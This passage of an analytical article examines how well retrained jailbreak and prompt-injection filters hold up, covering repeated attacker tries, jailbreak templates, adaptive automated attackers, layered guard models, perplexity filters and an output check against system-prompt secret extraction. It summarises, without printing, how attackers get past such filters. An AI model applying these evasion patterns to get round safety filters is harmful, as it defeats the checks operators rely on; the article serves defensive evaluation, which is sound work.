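The success rate of the unseen attacks fell from 50% in the first phase to 20% in the last with the extra reward, and rose from 20% to 25% without it. The trends suggest that variety helps, but the two runs ended only five points apart, and the run with the reward improved mostly because it started much worse. Several runs of each kind would show whether the difference is real.

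RETA, a defence that trains an agent on varied attacks, did well against adaptive attacks, but it also trains the agent to reason in writing about whether each action fits the user's request. Adding such reasoning to training on a narrower set of attacks cut the success rate of unseen static attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%, so variety may explain only part of RETA's performance.

Nasr and colleagues' results also suggest that training on a prepared collection of attacks leaves large gaps. MetaSecAlign was trained on such a collection, and its developers reported a 2% attack success rate on a static test. Nasr and colleagues' search program raised the rate to 96%.

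### When retraining helps

All these results fit a simple condition: retraining helps against attacks from the range that the classifier has seen. Let *q* be the share of an attacker's next prompts that use strategies from the training data. The detection rate is then

*q · d_seen + (1 − q) · d_new*

where *d_seen* and *d_new* are the detection rates for familiar and unfamiliar strategies. Suppose they are 95% and 30%. If nine out of ten new prompts use familiar strategies, the classifier catches 88.5% of them. If only two out of ten do, it catches 43%.

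More examples of the same strategies would add little in the second case. Raising *d_seen* from 95% to 99% would increase the detection rate by less than one percentage point, while raising *d_new* from 30% to 40% would increase it by eight.

An operator responding to a new jailbreak can save time by having a language model write hundreds of variations on a few observed examples for retraining, much as Anthropic generates training attacks from descriptions of known jailbreaks. That should help against people who copy the jailbreak and change the wording. But the person who invented it can switch to another strategy, and the variations help against that only if the classifier learns something from them that both strategies share.

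An adaptive attacker also controls *q*, as in the two-by-two game, and will use familiar strategies only as long as they work. Over many rounds, each update makes the next attack take longer if the easy new strategies run out. Otherwise, the classifier can get better at detecting every old attack without slowing the attacker down. MalGAN evaded every updated detector within one pass, so its search didn't get noticeably harder in ten rounds. But ways to add features to a malware file may be easier to find than ways to rewrite a prompt so that it still works.

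### A test over many rounds

The best test would measure a classifier on fresh attacks after every update, over many rounds, at a fixed false positive rate. The published experiments each lack at least one of these:

| Experiment | Rounds of retraining | New attacks aimed at the retrained defence | Effect on harmless use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Tan | 10 | Yes | Not reported |
| Schwartz and colleagues | 1 | No | Reported only for other test sets |
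| Deng and colleagues | 2 or more | No, static test sets | Included in the F1 score |
| Liu and colleagues | 3 | Yes, after the last round | Almost no clean text flagged |
| He and colleagues' first experiment | 1 | Yes | A fifth fewer tasks completed |

Researchers could set the threshold of a chatbot's input filter so that it flags 0.5% of harmless prompts. With 10,000 harmless prompts, they could measure that rate to within about 0.14 percentage points. Attackers would get a fixed number of attempts per round. After each round, the researchers would retrain the filter on the attacks, reset the threshold to the same 0.5%, and let the attackers try again. Without the reset, a filter could seem to improve just by blocking more prompts of every kind.

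To test whether retraining keeps pace with new attacks, researchers could count the attempts an attacker makes before the first prompt that both passes the filter and works on the chatbot. If that number rose from 50 to 100 to 200 over successive rounds, retraining would be making the filter harder to beat. If it stayed near 50, the filter would only be catching up with old attacks. Detection rates would be less useful. Attackers can change the share of all attempts that the filter flags by sending more or fewer careless prompts, and the detection rate among only the prompts that finally got through is zero by definition.

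Attackers also get better with practice, which could hide an improvement in the filter. A second group should attack a copy of the filter that is never retrained. If this group needed fewer attempts each round while the number for the retrained filter stayed level, retraining would be offsetting the attackers' growing skill. The researchers should also rerun the old attacks after every update to check that the filter still blocks them. They should bring in some new attackers each round, since people who have already succeeded may keep using the same strategies.

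## How much protection an imperfect filter gives

Even a classifier retrained after every new attack will miss some attacks and block some harmless prompts. How much it protects depends on how many tries an attacker gets and what the chatbot does with the prompts that get through. It also depends on how rare attacks are, because when attacks are rarer, a larger share of the filter's alarms are false.

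### Repeated tries

If a filter misses a share *m* of attacks and every try is independent, an attacker who makes *n* tries gets at least one prompt past it with probability

*1 − (1 − m)^n*

If a filter misses 1% of adversarial prompts, an attacker's chance of getting at least one through is about 10% after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and 99% after 460. At a miss rate of 0.1%, the attacker needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance.

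Real attempts to get past a filter aren't independent. A static classifier normally gives the same prompt the same score, so resending a blocked prompt achieves nothing, and a slightly different prompt will usually get a similar score. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, measured this with five slightly altered versions of each of 100 clearly unsafe requests. Llama Guard 3 missed between 6% and 13% of the requests, depending on the alteration. At least one of the five versions got past for 20% of the requests, compared with the 39% expected if the misses had been independent.

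In another test, they put the same requests into 84 jailbreak templates collected from public sources. Llama Guard 3 missed only 10% of these prompts on average, but every request got past it in at least one template. Almost exactly the same result would occur if each prompt had an independent 10% chance of getting past the filter, or if eight or nine templates worked for every request and the rest never worked. In the second case, an attacker who finds a working template can reuse it for any request instead of facing a 90% chance of failure each time.

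An attacker who learns from failures also improves over time. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran an automated attacker that sent ten prompts per round and rewrote the most successful ones. Against one defence, 0.4% of attempts caused a leak in a 25-round test, compared with 3.8% in a 277-round test. The first figure is imprecise because it reflects a single leak in 250 attempts. At that rate, the longer test would have produced about 11 leaks, but it produced about 105.

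A prompt that gets past the filter must still work on the chatbot. If one in ten does, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries against a filter with a 1% miss rate has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance would be 63% if every prompt that got past the filter worked.

Wang and colleagues tested nine kinds of jailbreak against a small Llama 3 chatbot. The first version of the PromptGuard filter let 59.7% of the attacks through, but only 16.3% produced an answer that GPT-4o gave the highest harm score, compared with 23.7% without a filter. On one collection of 315 prompts, PromptGuard missed every attack, yet the chatbot gave such an answer to only 4.4% of them. All the protection against that collection came from the chatbot's own training.

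### When most alarms are false

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are attacks. A filter with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 990 attacks. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts, so only 9% of the prompts it flags are attacks.

In general, if *a* is the share of prompts that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate,

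*share of alerts that are real = a·d / (a·d + (1 − a)·f)*

When attacks are this rare, the false positive rate matters far more than the last few points of detection:

| False positive rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 990 | 100 | 91% |

Raising the detection rate to 100% would add ten real alerts to each row and hardly change the last column.

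This problem is hard to see in test sets because they contain so many attacks. In Lin and colleagues' test, 44% of the prompts were harmful, and 82% of the retrained classifier's flags were correct. If attacks made up only 0.1% of traffic, about 0.6% of its flags would be correct at the same detection and false positive rates.

This share determines what an operator can do with an alert. At two minutes per alert, checking all 10,980 alerts in the first example would take 366 hours. Automatically blocking every flagged prompt avoids that work but also blocks 9,990 harmless prompts. A flag still raises the chance that a prompt is an attack from 0.1% to 9%, which is a good reason to run a slower, more accurate check but not to close someone's account.

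### Measured false positive rates

Published false positive rates range from zero to more than 30%, mostly because researchers test filters on different kinds of harmless text. Wang and colleagues tested filters on 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't. Gradient Cuff flagged the most ordinary instructions, at 8.3%, and a version of SelfDefend flagged the most OR-Bench prompts, at 22.1%.

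PromptGuard's result is reported only as a score of 0.89, on a scale where 0 is SelfDefend's rate of 22.1% of OR-Bench prompts flagged and 1 is the best filter's rate. PromptGuard therefore flagged about 2.4% of the prompts if the best filter flagged none, and slightly more if the best filter flagged some.

Another collection, NotInject, contains harmless prompts with one, two or three words that are common in prompt injections. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced it after finding that filters had learned to treat such words as proof of an attack. PromptGuard and a rival filter both flagged a harmless sentence containing the word "ignore". *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested newer filters on the same collection, and several raised more false alarms as the number of such words increased. The table combines some of these results with Liu's, which cover both versions of PromptGuard:

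| Filter | Harmless text | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, first version | Emails, web pages and documentation (Liu) | 5.8% |
| PromptGuard, first version | Data returned by an agent's tools (Liu) | 31.9% |
| PromptGuard, larger 2025 model | Emails, web pages and documentation (Liu) | 0.1% |
| PromptGuard, larger 2025 model | Data returned by an agent's tools (Liu) | 0.6% |
| Granite | NotInject, one word → three words | 1.8% → 10.6% |
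| Qwen3Guard | NotInject, one word → three words | 0% → 3.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | NotInject, one word → three words | 0% → 2.7% |
| ShieldGemma | NotInject, one word → three words | 0% → 0% |

The 2025 PromptGuard is a large improvement, but most of its alerts would still be false if attacks were rare. If 0.1% of tool outputs contained an injection, only 10% to 12% of its alerts would be correct at the detection rates Liu measured.

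The NotInject figures rest on 113 prompts per group, so Llama Guard 4's 2.7% means it flagged three prompts. A filter that flags none of the 113 could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. But the NotInject prompts are deliberately difficult, so rates on ordinary traffic are probably lower. The most useful measurements come from an operator's own traffic, like the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues reported for Claude.

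Giving the filter more context can reduce false alarms without changing the model. WildGuard, an open classifier, flagged more than 10% of the OR-Bench prompts when given only the prompt and fewer than 5% when also given the chatbot's reply. The drawback is that the filter has to wait for the reply.

### Adding a second filter

An operator can add a second filter so that an attack has to get past both. The share that does is

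*P(both miss) = P(first misses) · P(second misses, given that the first missed)*

If two filters each miss 1% of attacks and their errors are unrelated, together they miss 0.01%, or one attack in 10,000. If the second filter misses half of what the first one misses, together they miss 0.5%, or one in 200. An attacker with 100 independent tries has a 1% chance of success in the first case and a 39% chance in the second. Each filter misses 1% in both cases, so the operator can't find out which case applies by testing them separately.

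False alarms also increase when the software blocks any prompt that either filter flags. If two filters each wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts and their errors are independent, together they block about 2%. Requiring both to flag a prompt cuts the rate to 0.01%, but then an attack needs to fool only one of them.

How much two filters overlap in what they block depends on the type of attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a filter that blocks improbable text and a guard model with eight billion weights, using the same 100 harmful requests in three forms. The first filter blocked all the requests that carried an odd-looking string of characters, but none of the fluently written attacks or plain requests. The guard model blocked between 96% and 98% of each form. Together they would stop every attack that uses the odd string, but an attacker who knows about both filters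 will write fluently, and then only the guard model offers any protection, missing 4% of the attacks.

The chatbot's own refusals also provide a second layer of protection. GuardReasoner, the filter with the lowest attack success rate in Wang and colleagues' tests, let 28.0% of attacks through, and 23.7% of attacks worked on the unprotected chatbot. If the filter's errors had been unrelated to the chatbot's, 6.6% of attacks would have succeeded against the two together, but 13.5% did.

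Nearly all of that gap comes from X-Teaming, the most successful of the nine attacks, which adapts over a whole conversation. It got past GuardReasoner 96% of the time and succeeded 92% of the time, about as often as with no filter. On the other eight attacks, the filter cut the average success rate from 15.2% to 3.7%, close to the 3.0% expected if the two layers' errors were unrelated. An operator who saw only the average across all nine would underestimate both the filter's value against ordinary attackers and its weakness against a capable one.

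Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, reports similar trade-offs for his own open-source tool. Adding one detector raised the tool's false positive rate on NotInject from 0.9% (3 prompts) to 3.8% (13 prompts). He then changed 20 attacks so that another detector missed all of them, but the full set still caught all 20. Without its trained classifier, the tool caught 14. However, he had aimed the changes at one detector, and Nasr and colleagues got past combined filters when they attacked the combination.

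Munirathinam also tested some of the detectors together on 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained injected instructions. The combination caught 22 of the 30. One of its detectors, used alone, caught none, although it had scored perfectly on an earlier test that Munirathinam wrote. His accuracy figures imply that the combination also flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents. That is a small sample, but a 10% false positive rate would make a tool very hard to use in an office.

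### Blocking badly written prompts

SeqGAN's prompts were more poorly written than those from any other source. In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Attacks with LSTM-Based Generative Adversarial Networks*, Rashid and colleagues propose countering such generators with a filter that checks each message's grammar, spelling and clarity, much as email filters have long used language errors to spot phishing. Attackers would then have to write coherent prompts, which Rashid and colleagues think are much harder to produce automatically.

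Their own results contradict this last point. The small Llama model in the same experiment took few resources to train, yet it wrote more correctly than the human attackers and got past PromptGuard most often. A language filter would mainly stop SeqGAN's prompts, and PromptGuard already catches all but about 22 of every 5,000.

Wang and colleagues tested a related idea, a filter based on perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text:

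*perplexity = e^(−average of log p)*

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to each token. A text whose tokens each have a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10, and at 0.001 the perplexity is 1,000. The filter blocked any prompt whose perplexity was above the highest in a set of plainly worded harmful requests. It let through every prompt from eight of the nine attacks and 62% of the prompts from the ninth, and the overall attack success rate stayed at about 24%. With this threshold, it also had the lowest false positive rate on OR-Bench of all the filters tested. A stricter threshold would block more of the badly written attacks, but it would also block more harmless questions that are badly written.

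This kind of strictness already causes filters to flag harmless prompts. Bassani and Sanchez added typing errors to 100 harmless prompts and ran them through 15 models. Eleven of the models flagged at most 3% of the misspelled prompts. The other four, all versions of IBM's Granite Guardian, flagged 1% to 3% of the original prompts but 7% to 62% of the misspelled ones, depending on the version and the kind of error. These four were also the best at catching slightly altered harmful requests, probably at least partly because they treated unusual writing as a sign of danger.

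Such a filter would more often refuse people who write in a second language, have dyslexia or type on a phone. It would also raise many false alarms. If GANs produced 100 of the 1,000 attacks in a million prompts, and the filter flagged 90% of those 100 and 5% of harmless prompts, it would find 90 GAN attacks and raise 49,950 false alarms. Writing quality could still help decide which prompts get a slower check, as long as bad spelling alone never leads to a block. Bassani and Sanchez suggest cleaning up the text before the classifier processes it, which might help with some errors without penalising the person who made them.

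### Checking replies for a known secret

One kind of filter works without judging meaning. Deep and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt containing three secrets, which were an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. Their attacker, also running on Gemini, was not given the secrets in advance. They tested nine configurations for up to 500 rounds, with ten prompts per round. In the table, a defence counts as broken when a single reply scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for severity, which usually means it contained all three secrets.

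| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Broke in round 9 |
| Pattern list and classifier, both checking prompts | Broke in round 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal credentials | Broke in round 49 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | Broke in round 84 |
| System prompt ranked above the user's text | Broke in round 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | Broke in round 277 |
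| All defences except the output check | 23 minor leaks in 5,000 attempts, none containing a secret |
| Output check alone | No leaks |
| All defences | No leaks |

The output check is a few lines of ordinary code that block a reply if it contains text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues ran the two configurations that include it three times each and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (Six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000, so one of these figures must be wrong.)

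Of the defences in the experiment, the classifier in the second row most resembles the safety classifiers in the GAN tests, and it broke within 390 attempts even with a pattern list. Each of the defences that broke had only one long run, so their exact order could easily change. Combining them worked much better than using any of them alone. Even without the output check, the worst leak scored 0.10, below the 0.30 that a single secret would have scored.

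The output check works because the secret is a known string. A random code of 16 letters and digits has about 8 × 10²⁴ possible values, so a harmless reply will practically never contain it by accident. The check isn't learned from examples, and persuasive wording doesn't affect it. Any prompt that gets the chatbot to print the code produces a reply containing the same 16 characters, which the software blocks.

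The result of zero leaks is weaker evidence of protection than it sounds, because the scoring program also looked for exact matches and could hardly find a leak that the filter had missed. If the chatbot had reworded or encoded a secret, the reply would have passed the filter and the scoring program would have counted it as safe. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. In the GAN experiment, where people read the replies, a similar check at the third level of Gandalf let some leaks through.

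Deep and colleagues didn't test harmless conversations either. A check for three random codes should cause almost no false alarms, but their check covers the whole system prompt, including ordinary instructions that a harmless reply might repeat. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells security testing, and their paper recommends the company's product.

Harmful content in general has no such list of strings. The same dangerous instructions can be written in countless wordings, languages and levels of detail, and a sentence that is dangerous in one answer may be ordinary chemistry in another. A program that looks for exact text would miss nearly all of them, so a filter for harmful content has to generalise from examples, which causes misses and false alarms. Exact checks suit rules that code can state completely, such as a list of addresses to which an assistant may send email.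 For credentials, Deep and colleagues recommend the simpler step of keeping them out of the prompt where possible, which leaves the chatbot with none to reveal.

### Deciding whether a filter is good enough

A filter is worth using if the harm it prevents exceeds the trouble it causes. For each prompt, that means

*a·d·w·H > (1 − a)·f·C + R*

where *w* is the share of detected attacks that would have worked without the filter, *H* the harm from one successful attack, *C* the cost of one false alarm and *R* the cost of running the filter. In the example with a million prompts, suppose 5% of the 990 detected attacks would have worked. The filter prevents about 50 successful attacks and raises 9,990 false alarms. Ignoring running costs, it is worth having if one successful attack does more harm than about 200 false alarms.

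A successful attack on a shop's chatbot may produce only an embarrassing screenshot, while wrongly refusing 200 customers could lose the shop sales. If the attack would have exposed someone's medical records, preventing it is worth 200 wrong refusals.

This calculation assumes that a blocked attacker gives up. If an attacker keeps trying until a prompt works, the filter has only delayed the harm. For subjects where one success could be catastrophic, the operator needs to count successful attackers instead. If 1,000 people each make 10 independent tries with a 0.1% chance of success per try, about 10 of them will succeed.

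A filter's speed and memory use also matter. In Wang and colleagues' tests, PromptGuard added almost no delay or memory use, while GuardReasoner was among the slowest and used the most memory. They rank 13 filter configurations by averaging five scores: attack success rate, share of attacks let through, delay, memory use and false positives. PromptGuard comes first, although it let through 60% of the attacks, and GuardReasoner's prompt filter comes last, despite having the lowest attack success rate. GuardReasoner would rank well above PromptGuard if only the first two scores, which measure security, counted. Because no single ranking suits every operator, Pfister and colleagues let the developer choose how much weight to give usefulness.

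Operators have to measure most of the quantities in the formula on their own systems. They can measure the false positive rate by running the filter on real traffic without blocking anything and having people check the flagged prompts. They should test a second filter on the attacks that the first one missed, and let testers attack the whole system under the same limits as real users.

The share of prompts that are attacks is the hardest to measure, because most of the attacks in the operator's records are ones the filter flagged. Labelling a random sample gives an unbiased estimate, but if 0.1% of prompts are attacks, a sample of 10,000 will contain only about ten. Finding ten would be consistent with a true share from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the number of real alerts per million prompts would be uncertain by the same factor of almost four.
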